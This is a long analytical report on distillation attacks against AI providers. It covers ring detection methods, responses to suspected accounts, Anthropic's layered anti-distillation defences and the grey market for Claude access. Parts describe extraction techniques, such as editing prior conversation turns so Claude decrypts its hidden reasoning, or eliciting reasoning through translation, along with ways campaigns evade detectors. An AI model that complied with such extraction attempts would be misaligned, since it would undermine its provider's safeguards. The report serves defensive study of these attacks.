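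The accounts in Moonshot's campaign were harder to link. There were hundreds of them, of various types, and they reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic says this variety made the coordination less obvious. No single company sees all of those routes, so graphs built from several companies' data would help.

A shared prompt can also link accounts. According to Khilar, Anthropic connected Alibaba's accounts because they all used one fixed prompt. A provider could add each distinctive prompt template to the graph as another attribute. Fraudar's weighting would then reduce the importance of templates that come with popular software, because thousands of customers share them.

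These are all campaigns that Anthropic managed to connect. Other operators may leave no such links.

### Finding a ring by its prompts alone

In October 2026, Khilar studied the harder case in which the accounts share no cards, devices or addresses, so the provider has only their prompts. The simulated campaigns again used 50 accounts, each as active as a typical user in the chat log.

Khilar's monitor converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its topic. It summarises each account's topics and subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks. It then picks the group of accounts whose departures from normal are most alike and scores how concentrated that group's topics are. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than nearly all the scores from past weeks without a campaign.

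One of the methods Khilar compared with this came from Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. Their test does not look for a group of accounts. It compares a batch of recent prompts with normal ones:

difference = similarity among normal prompts + similarity among new prompts − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Each term is an average over pairs of prompts. The difference is close to zero if the new prompts resemble normal traffic, and grows if they cluster around other topics.

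The table shows how often each method detected a campaign of AI-generated maths questions over 24 weeks. Khilar set every threshold so that false alarms should have occurred about 1 per cent of the time.

| Method | Campaigns detected | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar's monitor | 93% | 0.7% |
| Liu and colleagues' test | 60% | 11.6% |
| Fraudar | at most 1% | 2.9% |
| Checking each account separately | at most 1% | 5.3% |

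Khilar ran Fraudar on a graph that linked accounts to the topics of their prompts, and many honest users ask about the same topics. Its failure there is not evidence against using it to link accounts by cards and devices.

Liu and colleagues reported much better results for their own test. It wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of normal batches, caught every batch made up entirely of extraction prompts, and caught 59 per cent of batches in which only one prompt in 20 was for extraction. The difference in false alarms probably comes from how each study chose its normal prompts. Liu and colleagues set the threshold and tested it on prompts from the same collections, while Khilar tested on prompts from later weeks, when people had started to ask about other things, as a provider's customers would.

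In the 17 weeks not used to design the monitor, different versions of it caught 86 to 100 per cent of simple campaigns, with about 2 per cent false alarms. When the campaigns also contained ordinary prompts, two versions caught none. A third, which compares the direction of each account's departure from normal but ignores its size, caught 50 to 96 per cent. Campaigns on a broad mixture of topics were much harder to detect, and in the earlier weeks the original monitor caught only 1 per cent of them.

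Khilar trained a small student model on the answers that each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that evaded every detector raised its maths score by at most 42 per cent as much as the easily detected campaign did. This result may not apply to large labs, because it comes from one very small model and one maths test. Students that already had most of the skill learned as much from campaigns that were harder to detect as from the easily detected one.

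### Honest groups that look like rings

Khilar concludes that benign coordination determines what a provider can detect. For example, a homework deadline can lead hundreds of students to work on the same problems. A campaign triggers an alarm only if it is more distinctive than almost every honest group.

Benchmark runs can set off the original monitor, as they do Khilar's topic counts. When an honest team spread a standard set of maths problems over three or ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm in 79 to 80 per cent of weeks, about as often as for extraction. A benchmark that covers many subjects caused alarms in only 2 to 7 per cent of weeks. The monitor detects groups of accounts that concentrate on the same unusual topic, whatever the answers will be used for.

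Better analysis of the prompts cannot completely solve this. Suppose a group of honest accounts behaves exactly like a campaign in a proportion π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a proportion α of weeks. Any test that uses only the prompts then detects at most α / π of campaigns. If π is one week in five and α is one week in a hundred, that is at most 5 per cent. To do better, the provider needs other evidence, such as who owns the accounts.

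Relays may be the extreme case, because the prompts they forward can come from real users. A relay might still stand out if it mixed several people's conversations in one account or forwarded only the most valuable requests, but Khilar did not simulate one.

### Small rings among many accounts

These detection rates, like those for the topic counts, came from small populations. Khilar's test groups contained 64 to 364 accounts in the first 24 weeks, and the 50 campaign accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of each. When ring members made up 2.5 per cent of accounts or less, no detector caught many campaigns while keeping false alarms near the intended rate.

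The monitor missed the ring because it picked other groups first. In populations of up to 10,000 accounts, the ring's members still scored above the alarm threshold whenever Khilar specified which accounts to score. A version that examined up to 20 groups found 93 to 100 per cent of simple campaigns at these sizes, but only with thresholds that Khilar set after seeing the test results. With thresholds a provider could use in practice, its false alarm rate was at least 5 per cent.

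The data has other weaknesses. The chat log, WildChat, records consumer conversations, which may not resemble companies' API traffic. It identifies people only by a scrambled IP address. Khilar treated each address as an account, which merges people who share an address and splits people who change theirs. The analysis left out accounts with little activity, which a patient operator might use. By Khilar's measure, honest users acted alike about twice as much in the later period as in the earlier one, so a provider would have to measure this similarity on its own traffic.

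Prompts are much more useful when the provider already knows part of a ring. Khilar gave the program 30 per cent of a ring's accounts, as if shared cards had revealed them, and the program then added the 50 accounts whose topics moved most closely with theirs. This recovered 96 to 100 per cent of the ring in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. A provider should expect less, because Khilar set the thresholds with hindsight and knew the ring's size. The program also added honest accounts. With 15 of the ring's 50 members already known, only 35 were missing, so if all 50 additions were new, at least 15 were honest.

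Khilar also simulated a way to find links that does not depend on past traffic. The provider slows a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts become busier in response. The test exposed every simulated campaign that moved its work to other accounts. But honest teams that automatically switch accounts when one slows down also triggered it 82 to 98 per cent of the time, and the experiment took 12 weeks.

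## What defenders do after detection

Once a provider has flagged a group of suspicious accounts, which probably includes some honest ones, it can slow them down, challenge them, ask who owns them, block them, or keep answering but make the answers less useful. Harsher responses usually hinder an extraction operator more, but they also harm honest users more when the detector is wrong. Most responses also reveal which accounts the provider suspects to an operator who notices them.

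### Slowing a client down

The mildest response is to reduce the number of requests each account can make. Suppose a provider had cut the average use of the 3,500 Alibaba accounts active at the campaign's peak from about 470 exchanges a day per account to 47. The campaign's total would have fallen from about 1.64 million exchanges a day to about 165,000, and its operator would have needed another 31,500 accounts to restore the original volume.

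An honest company under the same limit might find its overnight job still running the next evening. It could complain, and the provider could lift the limit within minutes, so slowing a customer's requests suits cases where the evidence is weak. But a tenfold cut is almost as bad as a block for a company whose chatbot serves shoppers in real time.

A delay that looks like ordinary congestion reveals little about the detector. But APIs commonly return an error message when a customer exceeds a limit, because honest developers need to know when their programs should wait and retry. Someone running several extraction accounts can use the same message to work out which accounts have new limits.

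### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a short test, such as typing distorted letters or picking out photographs of buses, that people should pass and programs should fail. A program can get around it by sending the test to a paid human. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama and colleagues, 2010) used old job advertisements to trace pay for this work. In 2007 employers offered as much as $10 for 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs. A typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and 75 cents in 2010. The paper concludes that website owners should treat a CAPTCHA as a small charge on abuse, and compare the charge with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects.

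At $1 per 1,000, an operator who had to solve one CAPTCHA for each of 5,000 new accounts would pay $5.

Programs later became better than people at solving CAPTCHAs. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared their speed and accuracy with results other researchers had published for bots. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50 to 84 per cent of the time, while bots took less than a second and were right 99.8 per cent. The comparison is a little uneven because people and bots were tested in separate experiments, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

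By 2026 an abuser did not need a specialised solver to get past CAPTCHAs. The open-source agent OpenClaw passed both kinds that Fayolle and colleagues tested it on. CAPTCHAs are still as much of an obstacle to honest visitors. In the advertising experiment by Dave and colleagues, only 4 per cent of the people who clicked on one ad solved the CAPTCHA behind it.

A model API can't use CAPTCHAs on individual requests because nobody is at an honest customer's server to solve them. A provider could show them at sign-up or in its chat app. Showing them to everyone reveals nothing about the detector, but if only suspects see them, an operator can open a few accounts in different ways and learn which ones the detector flags.

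### Phone numbers

Many websites text a code to each new customer's phone, on the assumption that most people have only one or two numbers. Operators can get around this by buying codes from sellers, who receive the messages on "farms" of SIM cards.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks this market by recording daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* study that introduced the index. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025, and the last column is calculated from these.

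| Country of the phone number | One verification | 5,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $24,650 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $16,200 |
| United States | $0.26 | $1,300 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $500 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $400 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Prices also vary by platform, from 8 cents for Meta and Shopify to $1.02 for WhatsApp. A page describing the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index gives a typical verification price of around 50 cents. None of these figures is for an AI provider, but one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so AI accounts are unlikely to be much more expensive.

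When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts with purchased phone numbers, 21 per cent of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90 per cent with another. The main difference was the kind of number. Virtual numbers, which companies rent in bulk over the internet, often carry data that identifies the company behind them, and many platforms refuse them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt and 21 per cent worked, each American account would cost about $1.24.

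Even then, 5,000 accounts would cost about $6,200, which is little for a company training a large model. Phone checks might matter more if combined with low limits per account. Matching Alibaba's volume at the pace of Moonshot's relay would have taken more than 270,000 accounts, which would have cost about $70,000 at the average price of an American verification. A provider could raise the price further by requiring the phone number, payment card and network address to come from the same country, but this would also inconvenience people who work abroad.

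### Identity documents

Banks have to go further because the law requires them to identify their customers. These "know-your-customer" checks exist mainly to prevent money laundering. A bank takes a new customer's name, address, date of birth and, usually, an identity document, and verifies the details against the document or independent records. If the customer is a company, the bank also asks who controls it and who owns a large share, commonly 25 per cent or more. It checks all these names against sanctions lists. It also asks what the account is for, so that it can later notice activity that doesn't fit, such as a small bakery receiving millions from abroad.

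The questions about ownership and purpose would be particularly useful to an AI provider. Ownership records can reveal a foreign subsidiary that an address check would miss, and the provider can compare a customer's traffic with the product the customer described. Neither is conclusive, because an operator can hide behind a shell company, as Anthropic says MiniMax did with its relay, and describe a plausible chatbot.

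AI providers ask for much less than banks do, and usually only for sensitive uses. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted certain advanced models on its API. Someone from the organisation had to present a government-issued document, which could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An operator who wanted 5,000 verified organisations within 90 days would therefore need documents from 5,000 people. Anthropic verifies applicants to its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use Claude for work that its safeguards might otherwise block. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* asks for details of the applicant and their organisation, a description of their security work and a commitment to certain security controls. This check shows how much a provider can ask of customers who want special access, though Anthropic did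 not design it to stop extraction.

Identity checks raise an operator's costs but don't rule out abuse, because operators can buy accounts that have already passed them. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler whose TikTok accounts include a "real-name verified" category, which implies that those accounts have passed China's national identity checks. Another shop sells Google advertising accounts with unusually high trust for between £5 and €300.

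An identity check requires an honest customer to hand over a passport scan, wait for approval and trust the provider to protect the data. Some people have no document that the provider accepts, and an employee may reasonably object to using a personal passport for a company account. As with a CAPTCHA, the check reveals suspicion only if the provider singles out particular accounts. Checking every customer who wants the most capable model avoids this, but it puts far more honest people through the process.

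### Blocking

Blocking harms an honest business more than any other response, at least immediately, because its product stops working. The security researcher whom OpenAI banned by mistake waited 11 days to get the account back. A provider therefore needs stronger evidence to block an account than to slow it. A guilty operator may lose only the price of a replacement account and any credit left on the old one.

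Blocking also reveals to the operator that the detector has worked. *Scraping airlines bots* (Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues, 2021) reports that when a commercial anti-bot service blocked a type of bot on airline websites, that bot's traffic disappeared, and its operators could replace it with a modified version within minutes or even seconds. The airline's IT supplier then could not see what the operators were doing until it found the new version.

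A provider can make a block less informative by waiting. If it bans 300 linked accounts on the same day, the operator can't easily tell which of them led the provider to the others. But the operator keeps collecting answers while the provider waits.

### The Amadeus decoy experiment

The airline researchers instead tried to deceive the scrapers with wrong but believable answers, so that the operators would neither notice nor adapt. The paper does not name the IT supplier, but two of its authors worked at Amadeus.

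The scrapers mostly worked for unauthorised travel agencies and fare-comparison sites, and their costly searches never led to a booking. The airline in the experiment received about a million requests a day, and its anti-bot service blocked nearly 40 per cent of them.

The researchers built a decoy, or honeypot, that imitated the airline's booking site. It regularly copied the layout of the real results page and obtained real fares from the supplier, which it could change before adding them to the page. The anti-bot service recognised a particular bot by its fingerprint and sent that bot's requests to the honeypot. In both runs, the researchers chose a bot that the service had already recognised but not yet challenged or blocked, so that a sudden change in treatment would not alert its operator.

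They planned to show the bot correct fares for three days, then raise the fare by 5 per cent in a random tenth of the answers. They would count the deception as a success if the bot's traffic stayed normal for 14 days after the first altered fare.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 16–18 December 2019 | 7 January–2 March 2020 |
| Share of the bot's traffic sent to the copy | 10%, then 50% | 100% |
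| Requests that reached the copy | 12,801 | 22,991 |
| Time with altered fares | None | 53 days |
| Reaction | Traffic dropped after 23 hours and disappeared after about 48 | No visible change |

The first run failed before the researchers had altered any fares. After 23 hours, the bot's traffic fell sharply on both the copy and the real site. When the researchers raised the copy's share of the traffic to 50 per cent, the traffic disappeared within about half an hour.

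The researchers later found a flaw in the copy. Many of the bot's requests contained a nonsensical combination of details, and the copy returned fares for these, while the real site returned a page saying that no flights were available. Such requests were useless for collecting prices, so the researchers suspect that the operators used them to test whether the site was genuine. A three-hour trial a few days earlier supports this, because the odd requests began only about two hours after the trial started. The evidence is still circumstantial because the researchers had not normally recorded the contents of the bot's requests and could not check whether it had sent similar ones before.

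For the second run, the researchers fixed the flaw and chose a more regular bot, which sent 300 to 500 requests in the same 40 minutes each day. They routed all of its traffic to the copy. The bot received altered fares for 53 days and kept sending about 410 requests a day. It stopped on 3 March 2020, the day after the airline's home country introduced its first major pandemic travel restrictions. The researchers think the operator had no more use for the fares.

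The researchers concluded that the operator either had no correct prices to compare with or used a check too coarse to notice a 5 per cent change. The bot sometimes repeated a search within a few minutes, which might have been a consistency check, but this did not expose the decoy. The researchers suggested that airlines could serve such bots old, stored prices instead of calculating new ones. Their results helped persuade the supplier to start building a decoy into its production system.

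Keeping the bot active also let the researchers study it. It searched for only 25 combinations of airports and used 13,897 network addresses, most of them for one request a day. From how often the addresses reappeared, the researchers estimated that the bot drew on fewer than 70,000 in total, few enough to put on a block list. Such a small pool may have been peculiar to this operator, because the same research group's 2022 study collected over 13 million addresses from four proxy companies.

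The experiment shows that one scraper did not react to small errors, but it does not show that the errors hurt its business. Only about 2,200 of the answers contained an altered fare, and the average fare was about 0.5 per cent too high. Larger errors might have done more damage, but the supplier knew from experience that bots left within minutes when prices were far from the real ones.

### Altering a model's answers

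The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly advise AI companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. But their September 2026 advisory also reports that the Chinese labs use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. It does not state how often these checks succeed.

A lab can probably check answers more easily than the fare scraper could. A fare changes from hour to hour, so a scraper has little to compare it with. A maths problem has a fixed answer, and a lab can run code to see whether it works. Labs have reason to check answers even if nobody is deceiving them, because models make mistakes and wrong answers are poor training data. Subtle changes would be harder to notice in essays or advice, where there is no single correct answer.

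It is therefore hard for the provider to spoil a student model's training without being detected. If it alters one answer in ten slightly, as the airline researchers did, the student would probably learn almost as much as before. If it alters enough to spoil the training, the lab's tests are more likely to detect the changes. Some researchers are trying to avoid this trade-off by changing the parts of a model's written reasoning that a student learns most from, while keeping the text coherent. Even if this works, the provider still has to decide who receives the altered text.

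The airline's system was fairly safe for people it mistook for bots. They might have seen a fare 5 per cent too high, and would then have received an error message when trying to book. Chiapponi and colleagues looked for that error in the normal logs during the experiment and never found it.

An AI provider's customers would have no such warning. They might build a product on faulty code or rely on a poor summary of a contract, and blame the model or themselves. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the provider with 10 million accounts discussed earlier would give worse answers to almost 10,000 honest accounts. Teams running standard maths tests would be at particular risk, because Khilar's monitor often mistook them for extraction campaigns. If a provider altered its answers to such tests, the teams could publish wrong scores.

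The provider would suffer too, because it relies on complaints to correct its detector, and a customer who gets slightly worse answers may leave without knowing why.

A dispute in June 2026 showed how customers might react. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, that it would secretly weaken the model's answers to requests aimed at developing advanced language models (quoted in Willison, 2026). It would do this by changing the prompt or adjusting the model itself, and expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The measure was separate from Anthropic's defences against distillation, which it said customers could see.

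After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible, as Willison reported the next day. The system would have affected only about 300 requests in a million, but honest customers could not tell whether theirs were among them. Secret alterations can therefore reduce trust among many customers who never receive them.

### Anthropic's October 2026 defences

A provider can also make its answers less useful to a rival by withholding the most valuable part from all users. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, or units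 of text.

许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence. The first restricts access to Claude's reasoning, which the API returns in encrypted "thinking blocks". The customer can't read these blocks but sends them back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers had found they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation.

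Anthropic's API now checks that each reasoning block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that preceded it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to have it drop the block and continue. For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and several other models, the rule covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw most of the abuse among new accounts. For the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers all accounts. On some models, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked one, which makes it harder for a banned operator to resume saved conversations on a new account.

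The second layer is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning, for example in translation. According to 许, its false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. The article does not give the unit, but the figure is most likely a share of honest requests, because the classifier blocks requests. If it wrongly blocked one honest request in 1,000 at random, a company that sent 10,000 requests a day would lose about ten. If the figure were instead a share of honest accounts, 999 in 1,000 would have no requests wrongly blocked.

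The third layer makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. In June it was more lenient with requests blocked by Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* said customers would not pay for tokens in most cases where the system passed a blocked request to another model.

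These charges fall mainly on those who make many failed attempts, such as the lab that Anthropic says tried more than 12,000 techniques. An honest customer who had one request in 1,000 blocked would waste about 0.1 per cent of the bill, and would probably be more annoyed by the missing answer. Charging also makes a visible block less useful to an operator, who can still learn what the classifier catches but has to pay for each blocked request.

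Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. At the average pace of Alibaba's accounts, that is enough time for about 40 exchanges. Anthropic acknowledges that its defences inconvenience some honest customers, and says it has given up a meaningful amount of revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

Some of these measures depend on detecting abuse, while others apply to honest and dishonest customers alike:

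| Measure | Does it depend on detection? | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Check for edited conversations | No | Some developers have to change their software |
| Thinking blocks tied to one account | No | Slower, longer answers after a change of account |
| Classifier that blocks requests | Yes | A few requests fail |
| Tighter limits and charges | Yes | Extra cost after a false positive |
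| Bans | Yes | Loss of access until an appeal succeeds |

The measures that need no detector can't lead to false accusations and reveal nothing about whom Anthropic suspects, but they still cause some inconvenience. For example, many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing its early messages with a summary, which the new check treats as an edit. Anthropic offers its own tool for this and warns that dropping the blocks instead can make answers use significantly more tokens.

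Anthropic attributes the 90 to 99 per cent fall to its new methods as a group, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from detection. Reuters attributes it to the safeguards that restrict access to the reasoning. This is plausible because the check blocks a common technique even on accounts that no detector has flagged. But the classifier was running at the same time, and it also covered older accounts that were exempt from the check. Anthropic could separate the two effects by comparing extraction from accounts opened just before and just after 31 August, although operators may have moved to older accounts to avoid the new rule.

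The fall also includes only extraction that Anthropic can detect. An operator using a method the company has not discovered would be missing from both the earlier and later totals.

Losing 90 per cent of the reasoning need not remove 90 per cent of the benefit. In Anthropic's test, according to 许, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, while a student trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 per cent. Operators can still collect summaries and final answers from accounts that look like ordinary customers, and the check on edited conversations does not stop them.

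## What the contest with scrapers predicts for AI providers

Operators who can no longer harvest Claude's reasoning will probably look for another way to get it. Websites have been through many rounds of this with scrapers, which tend to follow the same course. A website uses a signal to separate bots from people until some scrapers learn to evade it. Someone then packages the method and sells it to scrapers who could not have developed it themselves. The signal becomes less useful, and the website adds another.

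### How signals wear out

Amadeus has protected airline websites with a commercial anti-bot service since 2015. By early 2022 the service covered more than 80 airlines and the defenders were adding over 100 custom rules a week, according to Chiapponi and colleagues. The time scrapers needed to notice a new rule and change their bots had fallen from about 24 hours to a couple of hours by 2022, and the researchers assumed that the scrapers employed people to watch the bots around the clock. If a rule stops a bot only until its operator adapts, each rule had lost roughly nine tenths of its value.

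Amadeus also lost an easy signal, the time taken to solve a CAPTCHA. In 2018 one airline's customers took about 20 seconds on average. Scrapers forwarded their bots' CAPTCHAs to paid workers, who often took around 40 or 60 seconds, so Amadeus blocked anyone who took nearly 40 seconds or more. By 2022 the paid workers were as fast as the customers.

Meanwhile, some residential proxy companies had begun to sell evasion as a complete service that included changing fingerprints and CAPTCHA solving, so a scraper no longer needed much skill. The Amadeus researchers concluded in 2022 that the bots were winning. Some of these researchers later developed the delay test for proxies described earlier.

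Google went through a similar cycle with SerpApi, a Texas company with about 42 staff that sells Google's search results through an API, mostly for marketing tools. In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard, which sends a script to unfamiliar visitors' browsers and refuses those that don't respond correctly. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), Google says that SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first but that SerpApi quickly found ways to make its queries look human.

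In September 2025 Google removed an option that let tools fetch 100 results in one request. Tools then needed ten requests for the same results, and the marketing software company Semrush confirmed that the cost of a comprehensive analysis had risen tenfold. The change raised every scraper's costs without Google having to identify any of them. Another data seller, DataForSEO, built a workaround that cut costs by 80 per cent, but Google blocked it within five days, which shows that Google could react quickly too.

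Google sued SerpApi that December and has so far lost twice. Its technical measures seem to be working better. Schwartz (2026) notes in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that Google is now stopping many scrapers in other ways.

Many websites publish a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages in bulk, to stay away from some or all pages, but a crawler can ignore it. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to do so, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from a crawler that identified itself as Perplexity's, and another 3 to 6 million from one that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and changed its network address when sites blocked it. If both belonged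 to Perplexity, between a tenth and a quarter of its requests were disguised.

Perplexity replied that it fetches pages only when a user's question requires them. It also said that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a provider of cloud browsers for AI agents that Perplexity says it uses only occasionally. The Verge reported that Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and introduced new blocks against the disguised crawler.

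The two companies gave the same figure for the undeclared traffic but disagreed about who was responsible for it. AI providers also struggle to tell who is responsible for extraction that comes through a relay. Amazon and Reddit have since sued Perplexity over similar conduct.

### What a useful answer costs

Defenders rarely stop scraping altogether, so it makes sense to ask how much they add to its price. For extraction, the cost of each useful answer is

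(a/n + t) / u

where a is the price of an account, n is the number of queries it sends before the provider bans it, t is the price per query and u is the share of answers that are useful for training.

The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 averaged about 667 exchanges per account. If each account cost $10, an invented price, it would add 1.5 cents to each exchange. If the operator also paid 3 cents per query and could use 80 per cent of the answers, each usable answer would cost (1.5 + 3) / 0.8, or about 5.6 cents.

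Keeping each account inconspicuous is expensive, because fewer queries share its price. The table applies the same $10 price to campaigns described earlier.

| Reported activity | Exchanges per account | Account cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | about 2,800 | 0.4 cents |
| Average in Anthropic's February report | 667 | 1.5 cents |
| Xiaomi | about 270 | 4 cents |
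| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | about 56 | 18 cents |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 4 | $2.50 |

Apart from the February average, these figures cover periods of 2 to 20 days. The accounts may have sent more requests outside those periods, which would make each exchange cheaper. The cost also depends heavily on the price of an account. At 26 cents, the average price of an American phone verification, the account cost in the last row falls to 6.5 cents.

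Different defences change different terms of the formula. The next table starts from the example cost of 5.6 cents and changes one term at a time.

| Defence | Change in the example | Cost per useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter checks at sign-up | a rises from $10 to $20 | 7.5 cents |
| Faster bans | n falls from 667 to 40 | 35 cents |
| Fewer free credits and flat-price plans | t rises from 3 to 6 cents | 9.4 cents |
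| Hidden reasoning or altered answers | u falls from 80 to 40 per cent | 11.2 cents |

An average Alibaba account would reach an n of 40 in two hours, about as long as some accounts lasted under Anthropic's October defences. Fast bans have a large effect in the table only because the account costs $10, so a ban after 40 exchanges adds 25 cents to the cost of each one. If the account cost 26 cents, the same ban would add less than a cent. Fast bans therefore work much better when combined with strict sign-up checks, which raise the price of an account, than either measure does separately. Usage limits also reduce n, unless the account survives longer because it sends less.

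Reducing u raises the total cost even if accounts are cheap. But some changes that reduce u also make the product worse for honest customers.

The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as paying engineers to write the prompts. It also assumes that the operator always pays for the queries. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports that relays collect their customers' prompts and the model's answers and sell them as training data. The customers have already paid for those answers, so the relay's own cost per answer may be zero or negative. But many customers ask for things that are of little use for training, so u is probably low.

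### Four predictions and the evidence from 2026

If extraction develops as scraping did, specialist suppliers will appear, abusive requests will be mixed in with legitimate traffic, bans will make campaigns more expensive without ending them, and legitimate users will bear part of the burden.

The evidence is strongest for specialist suppliers. In *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, Dekker (2026) found a seller in a Chinese-language Telegram channel who offered access to Claude at six cents on the dollar. Dekker also examined a publicly available tool that mass-produces free accounts for an Amazon coding product that includes Claude.

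Six cents was one seller's price, but others charge similar amounts. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relays in June. The cheapest had a median discount of 97.8 per cent off the official price, and the tenth cheapest had a median discount of 94.1 per cent. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $60), or less than two cents on the dollar. (Lenhard gives the rate as $0.13, apparently by confusing yuan with dollars.) These prices are at the bottom of the market. Chinese buyers can usually expect to pay about 10 per cent of the official price, according to ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*.

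The trade has also split into specialised roles, as scraping did. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes account farms, platforms that supply phone numbers for sign-up checks, brokers who create false identities, and payment processors. Resellers do not seem to hide much. In The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, someone who works in a Beijing office building says that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models. The market had grown rapidly by October, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

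Much of the demand presumably comes from ordinary developers in China, so this market would probably exist even if nobody were training a rival model. But a lab can use the same suppliers, and Dekker found sellers openly advertising such accounts as suitable for distillation. At six per cent of the official price, a lab would pay about 0.2 cents for a 3-cent query and would not have to open any accounts itself. Some relays secretly substitute a cheaper model, but even if that halved the share of useful answers from 80 to 40 per cent, each useful answer would still cost only about half a cent.

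Abuse has also mixed with honest traffic, sometimes within a single account. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Merci, Anthropic, vraiment »*, describes a Claude customer who learned from an Anthropic email that hijackers were using the account to supply the resale market. Anthropic had detected a wave of such hijackings, in which intruders take over a customer's logged-in session. A hijacked account's payment method and much of its history are genuine, and banning it would punish the victim.

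The labs may send ordinary requests too. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and review its own software as well as to collect training data. This case, the relays and Moonshot's forwarded requests are good evidence that extraction is sometimes mixed with ordinary use, but they aren't enough to estimate how much of it is.

The prediction about bans is only partly confirmed. Campaigns do survive bans, as Alibaba's did by moving to its second pool of accounts, but it is less clear whether bans have raised costs. If bans had made accounts scarce, resale prices should have risen, but the seller Dekker found in November offered a 94 per cent discount, within the range of Lenhard's ten cheapest relays in June. This is a crude comparison between one offer and a ranking, and sellers with stolen accounts may be slow to pass on higher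 costs. Still, it gives no sign that access became much more expensive over five months when providers banned accounts in large numbers.

The campaign against OpenAI may be an exception, but OpenAI also fixed the flaw that the operators had used. If it had only banned their accounts, new accounts could have used the same flaw.

Measures against fraudulent accounts already burden honest users. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because operators most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts, so real students, researchers and founders now have more to prove. Anthropic also asks some users for a live selfie to compare with a government document. Honest users have to complete this check in person, but a relay's customers can leave it to the relay, and ChinaTalk found that cheap access from relays was still easy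 to buy.

Other drawbacks are smaller. The customer whose account was hijacked only had to log in again and was grateful for the warning. Honest developers have also had to put up with hidden reasoning and Anthropic's October rules.

### Why AI providers may do better than websites

Scraping is an imperfect guide because API customers pay for every answer, whereas anyone can search an airline's fares for free. At 3 cents each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $4.5 million. Long coding tasks can easily cost ten times as much, bringing the total to $45 million. That would deter a small company, though perhaps not Alibaba. At six per cent of the official price, however, the two totals fall to about $270,000 and $2.7 million. Price is therefore a much better defence if providers can close the discounted routes, including shared subscriptions and free trials.

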